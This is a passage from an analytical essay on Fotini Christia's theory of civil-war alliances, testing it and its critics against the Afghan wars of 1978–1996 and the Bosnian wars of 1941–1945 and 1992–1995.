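This argument is correct but incomplete, because whether B should leave A for C depends on the odds. Suppose that B has a 90 percent chance of winning with A, and then a 50 percent chance of surviving as an independent group. With C, those chances are 60 and 80 percent. If B is destroyed whenever it loses, it survives 45 percent of the time with A and 48 percent of the time with C, so it should leave. But if its chance of winning with C is only 50 percent, its chance of survival with C falls to 40 percent and it should stay. Staniland points out that leaving can also be dangerous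 in itself, because allies may attack a group once it starts to change sides.

Christia's reply therefore explains why a weak group may abandon a strong ally, but it gives less reason to think that groups want the smallest coalition able to win. A has nothing to fear from B, so its only reason to avoid extra partners is having to share with them, and it might accept a slightly smaller share for a better chance of winning. A weak group might even be safer with more partners. In the model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, a third member can protect the weakest by refusing to help the strongest expel it. Wanting to survive and wanting a large share can therefore favor coalitions of different sizes.

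Some evidence supports Christia's argument. *Who Joins and Who Fights?* (2020) combines a mathematical model with data on rebel groups and finds that coalitions are more likely when the potential partners are about equally strong and their combined strength is not too high. The first result is consistent with groups fearing a stronger ally. The second suggests that groups don't simply seek as much combined strength as possible. However, the study covers tacit coalitions, which rest on informal cooperation, and acknowledges that rebels may attack the same government because they are competing with each other.

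### Rebels who are too weak to win

Most civil wars are guerrilla wars, at least at the start. A small band with light weapons hides in remote areas, gathers supporters and tries to exhaust the government. Pischedda's second objection is that such a group is far from being a winning coalition. It may believe it will become strong enough later, or it may win without ever becoming the stronger side if the government gives up first. In either case, the current balance of power is a poor predictor of who will win.

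Such rebels often fight each other when they seem to need every ally. In Algeria, the National Liberation Front fought a rival independence movement, mostly between 1955 and 1957, and wiped it out. By 1956 France had 400,000 troops in the country, and the Front had 15,000 to 20,000 regular fighters. Pischedda finds the same pattern in the Angolan war against Portugal and among Kurdish rebels in Iraq. Staniland raises a related question about the long insurgencies in Burma, northeastern India and the southern Philippines. If the rebels there are unlikely to win, a theory about sharing the gains of victory doesn't explain why they ally and fight as they do.

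Christia replies that her theory does cover these wars. When the government is dominant, small changes in power don't affect who can win, so alliances should shift less often. The theory is about probabilities, so a list of exceptions doesn't refute it, and Pischedda himself says he didn't select his cases at random. She argues that the proper test is whether alliances shift less often in wars with a dominant government, and she reports in her book that they do.

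That addresses how often alliances change, but Pischedda asks whom weak rebels choose to fight. If no combination of rebels can win, the idea of a minimum winning coalition gives them no reason to ally with or fight each other. Algeria also shows that preponderance doesn't make victory imminent. France was far stronger than the rebels for years but didn't win, and Algeria became independent in 1962. Groups that expect to outlast a stronger enemy may have no reason to bandwagon, even when they look hopelessly outnumbered.

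Pischedda suggests another explanation in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues. Rebel groups that draw on the same population may fight each other to become its only armed movement, because the winner can absorb the loser's fighters and supporters. This is most attractive when the fight would be quick and the government could not exploit it. As in Christia's theory, the rebels would still want gains and fear betrayal, but they would be trying to build a force that can win later instead of joining one that can win now.

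### Recognizing a minimum winning coalition

Pischedda's third objection is that it is often hard to tell whether an alliance in Christia's case studies was a minimum winning coalition. Christia usually shows that an alliance was gaining power and that a weak member then left. To show that the member joined a minimum winning coalition, she would also need to establish that its new alliance was strong enough to win and that no smaller alliance would have been.

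Christia concedes that no one can measure this definitively, but says her book uses objective measures of each alliance's relative power. Such measures can show which side is ahead and whether its lead is growing, but they are less useful close to the threshold, where the theory most depends on them. For example, B and C appear to lead A by ten points, but if both were 10 percent weaker than they looked and A were 10 percent stronger, the sides would be equal.

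The prize is also hard to measure. Staniland asks whether a group has more power after a war if it gets the language policy it wants but not the agricultural policy, or the other way around. Christia replies that groups facing destruction care about survival first, and that a strong group's promises about policy are no more reliable than its promise to let the others exist. This reply is convincing when a state has collapsed and any group might be wiped out, but less so when a group is fairly safe and bargaining over the terms of a settlement.

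Researchers can test whether weak groups leave allies who are growing too strong, even if they don't know the exact threshold. They need to measure power before the switch and decide in advance whether to use the balance of power in the whole country or in a single region. Pischedda and Christia disagree over Bosnia partly because Christia explains some of the alliances there by regional balances of power. A researcher who can choose the region after seeing who allied with whom can much more easily find a balance that fits the claim.

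## Afghanistan before the Taliban took Kabul, 1978–1996

Christia developed her theory partly from the Afghan war of 1992–1998. Staniland notes in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues that she then tested it on other cases, including the Afghan war of 1978–1989. The later war shows in most detail how she thinks alliances work, but it isn't an independent test, because a theory is expected to fit the events it was based on. The earlier war and her data on individual commanders are more independent tests.

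### The parties

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978, and Soviet troops invaded in December 1979 to support them. The mujahedin, a collection of Islamic rebel groups, fought both. The Soviet army left in 1989, but the communist government, by then led by Mohammad Najibullah, survived until April 1992. Four armed parties then did most of the fighting over Kabul.

Jamiat-i Islami was mostly Tajik. Burhanuddin Rabbani was its political leader and Ahmad Shah Massoud its most powerful commander, with a base in the Panjshir valley north of Kabul. Hizb-i Islami, led by Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, was mostly Pashtun and had long been Pakistan's favorite. Abdul Rashid Dostum's Junbish-i Milli was built around the Uzbek militia he had commanded for the communists. Abdul Ali Mazari led Hizb-i Wahdat, the party of the Hazaras, a mostly Shia minority from the central highlands. Abdul Rasul Sayyaf's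 Ittihad-i Islami, a smaller Sunni party, usually sided with Rabbani.

Some of these enemies had started out together. A biographical file on Massoud in *Dossiers of rebel field commanders* (1999) lists Rabbani, Hekmatyar and Sayyaf among the founders of Muslim Youth, an organization Massoud joined as a student in Kabul. All four wanted an Islamic state, but Hekmatyar still fought the other three for control of it.

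### The war against the communists

In *The Afghan Communist-Mujahedin War, 1978–1989* (2012), a chapter of her book, Christia tests whether alliances followed relative power in this war too, and whether groups split after heavy or uneven losses. She acknowledges that some readers may consider this war an easy test, because the parties were more ethnically mixed than they later became and fought largely over ideology, which may restrict a group's choice of allies less than ethnicity does. She concludes that her theory holds across different periods and regions of Afghanistan.

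The history of the Hazara highlands fits the theory less well. *The Dissipation of Political Capital among Afghanistan's Hazaras* (Ibrahimi 2009) describes how a regional council took over when the government lost control in 1979. Radical Islamist groups soon overthrew the council and fought each other for most of the 1980s. By the second half of the decade they had reached a stalemate, each confined to its own pockets of territory. Eight organizations formed an alliance in Tehran in 1985, which let them negotiate jointly with the Sunni parties but didn't stop the fighting at home.

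In July 1989 the Hazara groups went further and agreed to merge into a single party, Hizb-i Wahdat. They expected the Kabul government to fall soon, and the Sunni parties based in Peshawar, Pakistan, had left them out of talks on an interim government. The merger was therefore a response to relative power, as Christia would expect. But its founders wanted every Shia group to join rather than trying to keep the party small, and they pressured or intimidated those that hesitated. They had planned a central council of 36 members, but it grew to more than 80 as they brought in more factions.

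The small groups wanted equal representation in the new party, Wahdat. The two strongest, Nasr and Pasdaran, insisted on representation in proportion to size and got it, which matches Gamson's rule for dividing a prize. All but one of the groups then officially dissolved and gave up their separate military structures, and with them the independence that Christia assumes armed groups fight to keep. Some had little choice. In Jaghori district, a commander named Wasiq kept his force together after his leaders had agreed to unite, and Wahdat's fighters defeated it in 1993.

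Pischedda argues that rebels who draw on the same population try to create a single movement. This explains the Hazara merger better than the search for a minimum winning coalition does. Christia could reply that her theory takes the formation of groups as given, but then it would leave out the most important change in Hazara politics during the war.

### Individual commanders

Most histories of these wars describe the decisions of parties and their leaders. In *The Theory at the Commander Level in Afghanistan, 1978–1998* (2012), another chapter of the book, Christia asks whether the commanders below them behaved the same way. She reasons that a theory deserves more confidence if its predictions hold at several levels.

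Christia's data cover the commanders' ethnicity, language, education and sources of influence. The list of tables and figures in her book shows that she also recorded how well they performed in battle, how many fighters they had at their peak, who their enemies and rivals were, and whether they signed protocols, the written agreements that the communist government used to make truces with local commanders. This lets her compare the influence of a commander's identity with that of his military position. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Pischedda praises the commander data as especially innovative and accepts that they show the same logic applies below the level of parties.

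The idea of a minimum winning coalition is harder to apply to a single commander. A man with a few hundred fighters could decide who held a valley but not who won the war, and he might sign a protocol because he needed money or wanted his village left alone. Evidence that commanders allied with strong neighbors or abandoned losing ones would support Christia's general claim about relative power, but it wouldn't show that they wanted the smallest coalition able to win.

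### Taking Kabul and dividing it, 1992–1994

To study the war that followed, Christia interviewed former warlords and mujahedin and collected religious rulings, Taliban decrees, press reports and declassified American documents. Troop numbers were hard to establish, so she tracked changes in power mainly through territory, using digitized declassified Soviet maps to measure gains and losses province by province (Christia 2012, *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998*). This measure is consistent, but it can't fully capture the importance of Kabul, where a few streets could matter more than a large area of mountains.

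The table shows the main changes of side up to September 1996. The last column is a rough judgment based on who held which territory.

| Date | Change | What had just happened | Side joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1992 | Dostum leaves the communists for Massoud and Wahdat | Moscow had ended its aid to Kabul | Unclear, but stronger once he joined |
| Winter 1992–1993 | Wahdat leaves Massoud for Hekmatyar | Massoud and Dostum had taken most of Kabul | Weaker |
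| January 1994 | Dostum leaves Massoud for Hekmatyar and Wahdat | A peace accord had left Dostum out | Weaker |
| March 1995 | Wahdat makes a deal with the Taliban | The Taliban had routed Hekmatyar, and Massoud was attacking Wahdat | Rising nationally, weaker in Kabul |
| 1995 | Dostum cooperates with the Taliban | Massoud had driven his rivals out of Kabul | Weaker around Kabul |
| May–June 1996 | Hekmatyar joins Rabbani and Massoud | The Taliban held the south and west | Probably weaker |
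| 1996 | Dostum returns to Massoud's side | The Taliban were threatening, and then took, Kabul | Weaker |

Seven changes in about four and a half years is several times the average rate in Christia's 53 wars, although she may count changes differently. No group was dominant in these years, so the high rate fits her prediction that changes are more frequent in evenly balanced wars.

Sinno (2008), in *Explaining the Taliban's Ability to Mobilize the Pashtuns*, argues that the communist government collapsed when its factions realized that Moscow's support was about to run out. Dostum's militia had depended on that support. When Najibullah tried to replace a Tajik general in the north with a Pashtun, officers there rebelled and Dostum joined them. Their complaint was about ethnicity, but they revolted just as Najibullah was losing the means to pay for their loyalty.

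Wahdat was looking for allies at the same time. According to Ibrahimi, it had asked for a quarter of the power in a future government, and some Sunni parties had answered that the Shia were not a significant community. After three days of debate, Wahdat's central council decided to seek an alliance of the country's historically deprived ethnic groups and sent out fifty delegations. These efforts led to an agreement in April 1992 at Jabal us-Siraj, north of Kabul. Massoud became head of a joint council, with a Wahdat leader as his deputy, and Dostum took charge of military affairs.

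This sequence fits poorly with Christia's claim that groups choose an ally first and appeal to identity afterwards. Wahdat had a power-related reason to seek allies, but it had the idea of an alliance of minorities before it chose them, and that idea guided where it looked. However, Massoud and Dostum were also the commanders best placed to take Kabul from the north, so Wahdat might have approached them even without that idea.

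Their forces entered Kabul in late April and drove Hekmatyar's men out within days. The coalition broke up almost at once. Human Rights Watch reports that Wahdat and Ittihad began fighting in the west of the city in May, and that Wahdat later fought Jamiat too. In December Rabbani, the interim president, had a council extend his term, although most other parties boycotted the council. By early 1993 Wahdat had allied with Hekmatyar, who was shelling the city from the south.

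On 11 February 1993, forces of Jamiat and Ittihad attacked Afshar, the district where Wahdat had its headquarters. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan's Afshar Agonies Remembered* (2015) cites victims' accounts of about 80 summary executions and more than 700 kidnappings in three days. Only 80 to 100 of those kidnapped returned, after their families paid ransoms. The attack gave the Hazaras good reason to fear a victory by their former allies, but it can't explain why Wahdat turned against the government, because Wahdat had already done so.

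Dostum stayed with Massoud for almost another year. In March 1993 the mujahedin leaders signed an accord in Islamabad that made Hekmatyar prime minister, but he soon resumed fighting. Dostum was not a party to the accord, and he complained that the government refused to give his movement a recognized place. On 1 January 1994 he joined Hekmatyar in an attack on Massoud's forces in Kabul.

In 1992 Hekmatyar had justified shelling the capital by citing the presence of Dostum's "communist" militia there. He dropped this objection when the militia became useful to him, as Christia expects of such justifications. His new coalition with Dostum included three of the four main parties and looked strong enough to win. But by the middle of 1994 Massoud had driven Dostum's men from their main positions in the city. Either the partners had overestimated their combined power or they couldn't use it together.

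### Mazari's deal with the Taliban

The alliance with Hekmatyar also divided Wahdat. Muhammad Akbari, another of its leaders, thought the party should have joined Rabbani and Massoud's government. Ibrahimi adds that Akbari opposed working with Dostum and with former Hazara leftists, whom many of the party's clerics regarded as godless. In September 1994 Akbari's followers fought Mazari's in Kabul and sided with Massoud.

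Wahdat had suffered badly at Afshar, so its split could fit Christia's argument that battlefield losses break groups apart. Ibrahimi, however, traces the split mainly to the argument over allies, so the alliance may have caused the split rather than resulted from it. In her reply to McAllister and colleagues, Christia accepts that an alliance with former enemies can cause a split, but says this is much more likely when a group is already losing power. Wahdat was already losing power, and the case doesn't show whether its losses or the argument over allies mattered more.

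The Taliban took the southern city of Kandahar in November 1994. By February 1995 they held about a third of the country's provinces and had reached the edge of Kabul, where they captured Charasyab, Hekmatyar's base. Hekmatyar fled east, leaving Wahdat without its main ally near the capital. Wahdat was now caught in southwest Kabul between Massoud and the Taliban.

Massoud attacked Wahdat in early March. Mazari then made a deal with the Taliban, who would move into his front-line positions and shield his men from Massoud. In return, Wahdat would hand over its heavy weapons. The deal might save Wahdat from immediate defeat, but it would leave the party with little bargaining power, because the weapons were also its best protection against the Taliban.

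The agreement failed within days. Some of Wahdat's fighters refused to disarm, and others joined the government's side. The Taliban suffered heavy losses, and Massoud drove them from the city in their first major defeat. They had taken Mazari prisoner, and he died in their custody on 13 March 1995. The Taliban claimed that he had seized a guard's weapon while they were flying him to Kandahar. His supporters believe that the Taliban tortured and deliberately killed him.

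Mazari's death illustrates the danger that Christia describes. A weak party trusted a stronger one, gave up the means to defend itself, and lost its leader. But she describes betrayal after victory, whereas the Taliban were losing when Mazari died and could still have used Hazara support in Kabul.

The weaker side also had a commitment problem, because Mazari couldn't guarantee that his fighters would obey him. The Taliban may have seen their resistance as a betrayal and thought they were punishing a partner who had broken the agreement. This doesn't excuse killing a prisoner, but it makes the case less clear evidence that strong parties exploit weak ones whenever they can.

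Mazari may not have misjudged the danger. If he expected Massoud to destroy his force within days, even a small chance that the Taliban would keep their word could have been worth taking. Wahdat's main faction later regrouped under Karim Khalili and fought the Taliban. What happened to Mazari didn't deter Malik, who made his own pact with the Taliban in 1997.

### New partners, 1995–1996

Massoud's victory in March 1995 left Rabbani's government in control of the whole capital for the first time. Dostum, who was still at war with the government, now cooperated with the Taliban without forming a full alliance, which put pressure on the government from two directions. In September the Taliban took Herat, the main city in the west, and by 1996 they threatened Dostum more than the government did. He made a truce with the government and openly joined Massoud's side after Kabul fell.

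Hekmatyar agreed to join Rabbani and Massoud's government in May 1996, after the Taliban had taken his base and much of his Pashtun support and Pakistan had shifted its backing to them. He became prime minister in June, and his party also received the ministries of defense and finance.

That was a large share for a man who had lost most of his army, and he would have received far less under Gamson's rule. Rabbani may have valued his standing among Pashtuns, whom the Taliban also claimed to represent, or may just have wanted one fewer enemy. The new coalition was still too weak to win. The Taliban captured Jalalabad, east of Kabul, in early September and entered the capital on the night of 26 September.

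### Which switches the theory explains

Dostum's record after 1992 is the best evidence for Christia's theory. He left Massoud when Massoud was the stronger, worked with the Taliban when Massoud had just taken all of Kabul, and returned to Massoud when the Taliban threatened them both. Someone with only the theory and a map could have predicted the direction of each move, but not the month. Hekmatyar's move in 1996 also fits, because he joined the weaker side against a growing power.

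These moves all support the idea of balancing, but they are weak evidence of whether the groups wanted the smallest winning coalition. The January 1994 coalition failed to take Kabul, and the 1996 coalition lost the city. A group that only wanted to stop the strongest party, and did not care how many partners it shared power with, would have behaved in much the same way.

The theory predicts that partners will quarrel once they have taken the capital, as they did in 1992, but it doesn't predict which of them will leave. Wahdat and Dostum were both weaker than Massoud and had the same reason to fear him, yet Wahdat left within months and Dostum stayed until 1994. An obvious difference is that Wahdat's men lived among their enemies in west Kabul, where they were fighting one of Massoud's allies, while Dostum had his own secure territory in the north.

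Explaining Mazari's deal requires a similar shift from the national balance of power to the local one. Nationally, no party was strong enough in March 1995 to make resistance hopeless, so Christia's theory gives no clear reason to join the Taliban. In southwest Kabul, however, Wahdat faced defeat within days. The local balance explains the decision well, but only if it is chosen as the explanation after the fact, and Pischedda raises the same objection about Bosnia.

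The theory is less able to explain the choices of officials and soldiers who had to find new patrons when the communist government fell. According to Sinno, Pashtun officials went over to Hekmatyar and Shia figures to Wahdat, while a faction of the communist party joined Massoud. Hekmatyar lost the battle for Kabul within days, so the Pashtun officials hadn't simply picked the winner. Ibrahimi describes the new alignments as largely ethnic, cutting across the old divide between communists and mujahedin. This is consistent with Christia's view that identity shapes groups more than it shapes alliances, but it means ethnicity helped determine how much power each group had to begin with.

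In *The Missing Ingredient*, Antonio Giustozzi notes that most of the literature blames the collapse after 1992 largely on factional and personal rivalries among the mujahedin. He adds that even comparatively unified parties such as Jamiat had no agreed idea of how to organize a state. These rivalries help explain why no lasting government emerged. They explain less well when groups switched sides, because Massoud and Hekmatyar had been rivals since the 1970s, while Dostum changed sides several times in four years.

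Foreign sponsors could alter the balance of power but could not choose their clients' allies. Sinno writes that Pakistan increased its support for Hekmatyar after the Soviet withdrawal, hoping to unite the mujahedin under Pakistani influence, but most of them continued to oppose him. Iran had even less control over the Hazaras. Ibrahimi reports that Iranian officials were wary of Wahdat, the Hazara party, because they found small, dependent groups easier to manage. They supported the party once it existed, but it often acted against Iranian interests. Pakistan had more success with the Taliban, who stayed united better.

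It remains unclear why the Taliban held together. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Staniland points out that the Taliban suffered setbacks in the mid-1990s that might have been expected to cause splits or coups. One was the defeat in Kabul in March 1995, but the Taliban took Herat six months later and captured Kabul the following year.

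## Bosnia in 1941–1945 and 1992–1995

Bosnia and Herzegovina went through two civil wars half a century apart. The three main parties in the second, from 1992 to 1995, were the mostly Orthodox Christian Serbs, the mostly Catholic Croats, and the Muslims, whom communist Yugoslavia recognized as a nationality and who now usually call themselves Bosniaks. Christia (2012), in *The Bosnian Civil War, 1992–1995*, calls this war the simplest case for studying alliances, because it had three groups of unequal power and one notable identity division, religion. She reasons that if identity determined alliances anywhere, it should have done so here.

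Christia spent nine months in the field, interviewing local leaders and convicted war criminals and collecting alliance agreements, memoirs, and data on casualties and territory. In the 1992–1995 war, the Croats fought alongside the Muslims, then against them, and then alongside them again. This is strong evidence against the simple theory that religion determines alliances, which would have led the two Christian groups, the Croats and the Serbs, to ally. It is weaker evidence for Christia's own theory because, as Staniland notes in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, she built the theory partly on this war. One of her tests of the theory was the Bosnian war of 1941–1945.

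### Who was strongest in 1992–1995

In 1991 Muslims made up about 44 percent of Bosnia's population, Serbs 31 percent and Croats 17 percent. The Serbs were much better armed, mainly because the Yugoslav army left them most of its heavy weapons when it formally withdrew in May 1992. A United Nations arms embargo made it hard for the Muslims and Croats to catch up. The figures below come from Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, and don't all refer to the same date, so they are only a rough guide.

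| Force | Troops | Tanks | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian government (mostly Muslim) | 110,000, plus 100,000 reserves | 40 | No figure |
| Bosnian Serbs | 50,000–80,000 | 300 | 800 |
| Bosnian Croats | 45,000–50,000 | 75 | 200 |
| Army of Croatia, in Bosnia | 15,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Fikret Abdić's Muslim force | 4,000–5,000 | No figure | No figure |

The government had about 49 percent of the troops in the three main armies, the Serbs 29 percent and the Croats 21 percent. These troop figures exclude reserves and use the midpoint of each range. But the Serbs had 72 percent of the tanks, the Croats 18 percent and the government 10 percent.

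If power is measured by troops, the Muslims were the strongest, and the theory predicts that the Serbs and Croats would ally against them. If it is measured by tanks, the Serbs were stronger than the other two combined, so an alliance between Croats and Muslims couldn't have won.

Christia cites two measures of power for Bosnia, the territory and the number of municipalities that each group and alliance controlled. By the end of 1992 Serb forces held about 70 percent of the country, and they kept most of it until the summer of 1995. Territory probably exaggerates their lead, since much of their land was thinly populated and the government held most of Sarajevo and several other large towns. Still, most of the evidence other than troop numbers suggests that the Serbs were the strongest party for most of the war, and Christia doesn't dispute this.

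### Allies, enemies and allies again

In early 1992, most Croats and Muslims supported Bosnia's independence from Yugoslavia in a referendum that most Serbs boycotted. When the war began in April, Croats and Muslims fought on the same side. In July the presidents of Bosnia and Croatia signed a cooperation agreement. The two weaker groups had allied against the strongest, as Christia would expect.

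In May 1992 the Bosnian Croat leader, Mate Boban, also met an enemy leader, the Bosnian Serb Radovan Karadžić, in Graz, Austria, to discuss dividing the country. According to Military Wiki, the main Croat army, the HVO, favored an ethnic partition, while a smaller Croat force, the HOS, fought beside the Muslims to keep Bosnia whole. On 9 August HVO men killed the HOS commander, Blaž Kraljević, and eight of his staff, and the HOS broke up. Christia's theory attributes splits within a group mainly to battlefield losses, but these Croats disagreed about what they were fighting for.

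Clashes between Croats and Muslims grew into open war in 1993. In January, international mediators had proposed dividing Bosnia into ten provinces, most of them dominated by one of the three groups. Croat leaders demanded that government troops in the provinces meant for Croats accept Croat command, and the government refused. The local balance was also changing because Serb forces had driven many Muslims out of other regions and into central Bosnia, where some joined the government's army.

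Croat forces later lost much of the ground they had hoped to control. According to the U.S. Department of State's human rights report for 1993, the fighting turned in the government's favor that fall, when tens of thousands of Croats fled or faced expulsion. Both sides killed civilians. Government troops killed dozens of Croats at Uzdol in September, and Croat forces massacred at least twenty Muslims at Stupni Dol in October.

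The Serbs took advantage of the war between their Croat and Muslim enemies. The State Department reported that Croat and Serb forces cooperated on the battlefield around Maglaj, a government-held enclave in central Bosnia, and caused extreme deprivation there. In other areas the Serbs helped Muslims against Croats. Staniland argues in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues that this help was temporary and opportunistic and didn't change how the parties would divide the gains. A Serb commander could lend artillery to one enemy for use against the other without planning to share any gains with either.

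The third change came under the Washington Agreement of March 1994, when Croats and Muslims stopped fighting and agreed to form a federation of self-governing cantons. The United States had put heavy pressure on both sides and on Croatia, which armed the Bosnian Croats and had troops in Bosnia. The Croatian government faced the threat of international sanctions over those troops and hoped for American support in regaining the parts of Croatia that Serbs held.

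### The dispute over regional balances

Pischedda argues in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues that the theory explains only the first of these alliances. By 1993 the Serbs were even stronger than at the start of the war, so the Croats and Muslims had more reason to stay together. The theory doesn't explain the renewed alliance either, because the Serbs had been the strongest party all along, so their lead gave the others no new reason to reunite. He attributes the reconciliation to intense American pressure, citing a history of the war by Steven Burg and Paul Shoup.

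At the national level, the theory could explain why the Croats and Muslims broke their alliance of 1992 if the Serbs were stronger than both combined. The alliance would then never have been a winning coalition, and neither partner would have given up much by breaking it. But the theory would not explain why they formed the alliance, since the Serbs already had the advantage in heavy weapons when the other two began fighting together. It also would not explain why the Croats and Muslims turned on each other instead of making peace with the Serbs.

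Christia answers that the regional level becomes important during periods of relative weakness, and that regional factors were critical to both Croat and Muslim decisions in 1993. In her book she treats eastern Bosnia, central Bosnia and Herzegovina as separate arenas. Pischedda accepts that there is evidence of groups within these arenas balancing against whoever was stronger. But he objects that she doesn't say why, or under what conditions, the regional balance should replace the national one.

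Before she replied to her critic, Christia had already written in the introduction to her book that local elites are often the key actors in alliances and splits, because they connect national divisions to the motives of individual fighters. But the condition she gives in her reply is too loose. If weakness makes the regional balance decisive, it should also have been decisive in 1992, when the Croats and Muslims were weaker than the Serbs. Yet her theory uses the national balance to explain why they allied that year.

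The theory is more likely to appear correct if a researcher can choose whether to apply it at the national or regional level. Three groups can form three pairs, so if one pair formed at random, a theory that named a pair in advance would be right a third of the time. If the national balance favored one pair and the regional balance another, a researcher free to use either would be right two-thirds of the time. The odds could be better still with several regions to choose from.

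Christia's data on municipalities could make the test stricter. For each municipality, she recorded whether and when war broke out and which group was in control. To avoid picking only the regions that fit the theory, a researcher could measure the balance in every municipality before the fighting, predict who would ally with whom, and count the failures along with the successes.

Even then, it would be hard to separate power from war aims, because both would lead to fighting in many of the same places. Where Croats were a majority before the war, their commanders probably had more men, but Croats also had a better claim to the area under any partition plan. A Croat attack on Muslims there could reflect a favorable balance of power or a wish to secure land before a settlement.

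Partition may be a reason to use regional balances. Christia's theory is easiest to apply when the winners take over a single state and divide control of it. If the parties expect to divide the land, each may care more about who holds a particular valley than about who is strongest in the whole country. This could explain why regional balances mattered more after the mediators published their map in January 1993. However, this rule differs from Christia's, and it should apply to Boban as early as May 1992, when he was already discussing partition.

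Christia also argues that relative power, rather than identity, explains alliances at both levels. She has good grounds for this claim, but it is more modest than the one Pischedda attacks. The regional evidence supports the view that local strength affected alliances more than religion did, but it doesn't show that the Croats or Muslims sought the smallest coalition able to win the war.

The American role in 1994 is less damaging to the theory, which, as Staniland summarizes it, has an exception for international interventions that decisively alter the balance of power. The case is therefore compatible with the theory but doesn't count as a success for it. Relative power may have affected the timing, because the Croats had lost ground to the Muslims and needed either peace or a stronger ally. The Serbs might have been that ally, but American pressure and promises made the Muslims a better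 choice.

Outside powers also reduced the commitment problem. In 1995 the Croatian army, Bosnian Croat forces and the government's army took large areas from the Serbs, whom NATO bombed for part of that time. The Serbs' share of the territory fell to about half. Such success should have made the weaker partner afraid of winning, but the alliance held until the Dayton agreement ended the war late that year. NATO then sent about 60,000 troops to enforce the settlement, so neither partner had to rely only on the other's word.

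### Fikret Abdić's war

The Muslims also fought each other. Fikret Abdić was a businessman and politician from Velika Kladuša, a town in the Bihać area of northwestern Bosnia. His company, Agrokomerc, had employed thousands of people there, and in the 1990 elections he had won more votes than Alija Izetbegović, who became president. Serb-held parts of Bosnia and Croatia surrounded the Bihać area during the war. In September 1993 Abdić declared it an autonomous province and soon made agreements with the Serb and Croat leaders.

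The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *Bosnia-Herzegovina* reports that UN officers already in the area then tried to arrange talks, but Abdić declined. In December Serbs from Croatia and Bosnia fought alongside his men. The Croatian Serbs wanted to protect supply routes through the Bihać area, while the Bosnian Serbs were already at war with the government. By the end of 1993 Abdić and his allies controlled large parts of the area. The government's army launched an offensive in August 1994 and captured his base, but he returned with Serb help later that year. His province collapsed in August 1995, after Croatia defeated the Serbs across the border.

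Abdić's revolt was both fractionalization and side-switching, since he led a faction away from the government and fought beside its main enemy. His 4,000 to 5,000 men were too few to decide the war. He joined the side that was stronger nationally and controlled the roads out of his territory, so his choice is easier to explain as bandwagoning than as a search for the smallest winning coalition.

In *Following the Money* (2008), an earlier study of this conflict, Christia argued that economic incentives can divide an ethnic group even when the wider war is between ethnic groups. A charismatic local leader can break the group's unity if he can guarantee his people's survival and give them access to money. Abdić was well placed to offer both. He had run the area's main employer, and his agreements with the Serbs brought some peace and opened up trade.

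This explanation overlaps with her later theory, because survival depended on the balance of power around Bihać, but it also treats money as a separate cause. It fits the case better than her argument that uneven losses make groups split. The war had done more damage to the Muslims of eastern Bosnia, where Serb forces killed or expelled much of the population, than to Abdić's home town, yet no comparable Muslim force in the east went over to the Serbs. Leaders there had little reason to think that the Serbs would let their people stay, so heavy losses alone didn't make switching sides a viable option.

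### Local deals in the war of 1941–1945

Leaders in the 1990s often justified their alliances by referring to the war of 1941–1945. In *The Bosnian Civil War, 1941–1945* (2012), Christia describes how they portrayed Serbs as Chetniks and Croats as Ustashe. The Chetniks were Serb royalists, and the Ustashe were Croat fascists. In April 1941, Germany and Italy set up the Independent State of Croatia, which included all of Bosnia. The Ustashe ruled it and killed Serbs, Jews and Roma on an enormous scale. The Partisans, the communist-led army of Josip Broz Tito, fought both movements.

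There is some disagreement over whether the 1941–1945 war in Bosnia was a civil war. Tito presented it as a war of liberation against foreign occupiers, and postwar Yugoslavia mostly adopted his view. Christia points out that Edmund Glaise-Horstenau, a Nazi officer, and the Chetnik leader Dobroslav Jevđević both described the fighting in Bosnia as a civil war. A civil war between local armies and a war against occupiers can happen at the same time, and in Bosnia each affected the other. The occupiers supplied the local armies with weapons and were a possible ally, though one that would eventually leave.

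The Partisans and Chetniks began as partners, rising together against the Germans in Serbia in the summer of 1941. MDWiki's *Partisan–Chetnik War (1941–1945)*, another volunteer-written account, attributes the revolt's early success to their cooperation. By November they were fighting each other. That month the Chetnik leader, Draža Mihailović, told the Germans that he didn't intend to fight them, and described the communist leaders as foreigners. Most Partisans in the region were Serbs, so Chetnik propaganda increasingly claimed that they weren't really Serb. This is a good example of leaders changing how they describe a group after it becomes an enemy.

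The Chetniks and Partisans fought over more than power. *Genocide and Resistance in Hitler's Bosnia*, a history by Marko Attila Hoare, traces the war between the two movements to long-standing social and cultural divisions as well as to differences in policy and ideology, according to its catalog summary. The Chetniks wanted to restore the monarchy under Serb leadership, while the Partisans wanted a revolution, so neither could achieve its aims and maintain a lasting alliance with the other.

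Many Chetniks then cooperated with the Italians, who supplied them as a militia against the Partisans. From the spring of 1942, several Bosnian Chetnik commanders also signed agreements with the Ustasha state, even though it had been massacring Serbs. The commanders recognized its authority and received supplies to fight the Partisans. These deals suited both sides while the Partisans were the more immediate threat, but the two sides still hated each other.

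Muslim leaders had even less reason to trust anyone, because the Ustashe wanted to absorb the Muslims into the Croat nation and the Chetniks wanted to exterminate them. Hoare explains in *Muslim autonomism and the Partisan movement* that Muslims who wanted self-rule for Bosnia looked for help against the Ustashe from the Germans, the Italians, the Partisans and even the Chetniks. Elsewhere he argues that the Muslim elite disagreed less about ideology than about how to protect its position and the Muslim population. He also finds that Muslims were relatively unwilling to fight one another, unlike the followers and opponents of Abdić fifty years later.

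This supports Christia's emphasis on survival. It supports the rest of her theory less well, because these leaders were mostly looking for a protector, and a group in danger of extermination has little reason to calculate its share of a future government.

### The alliance that never formed

Christia writes in her introduction that there appears to be "no such thing as an impossible alliance" in a multiparty civil war. Staniland responds, in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, that Yugoslavia's Communists never aligned with the Ustashe during the war. He thinks a group that cared only about power might have done so, especially when others in a similar position were changing sides.

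The Partisans would consider at least a temporary arrangement with Germany, the fascist occupier that had put the Ustashe in power, but they formed no alliance with the Ustashe themselves. In March 1943, during a major Axis offensive, Partisan delegates met German officers, arranged a prisoner exchange and discussed a truce that would have left the Partisans free to fight the Chetniks. The German government rejected any wider agreement.

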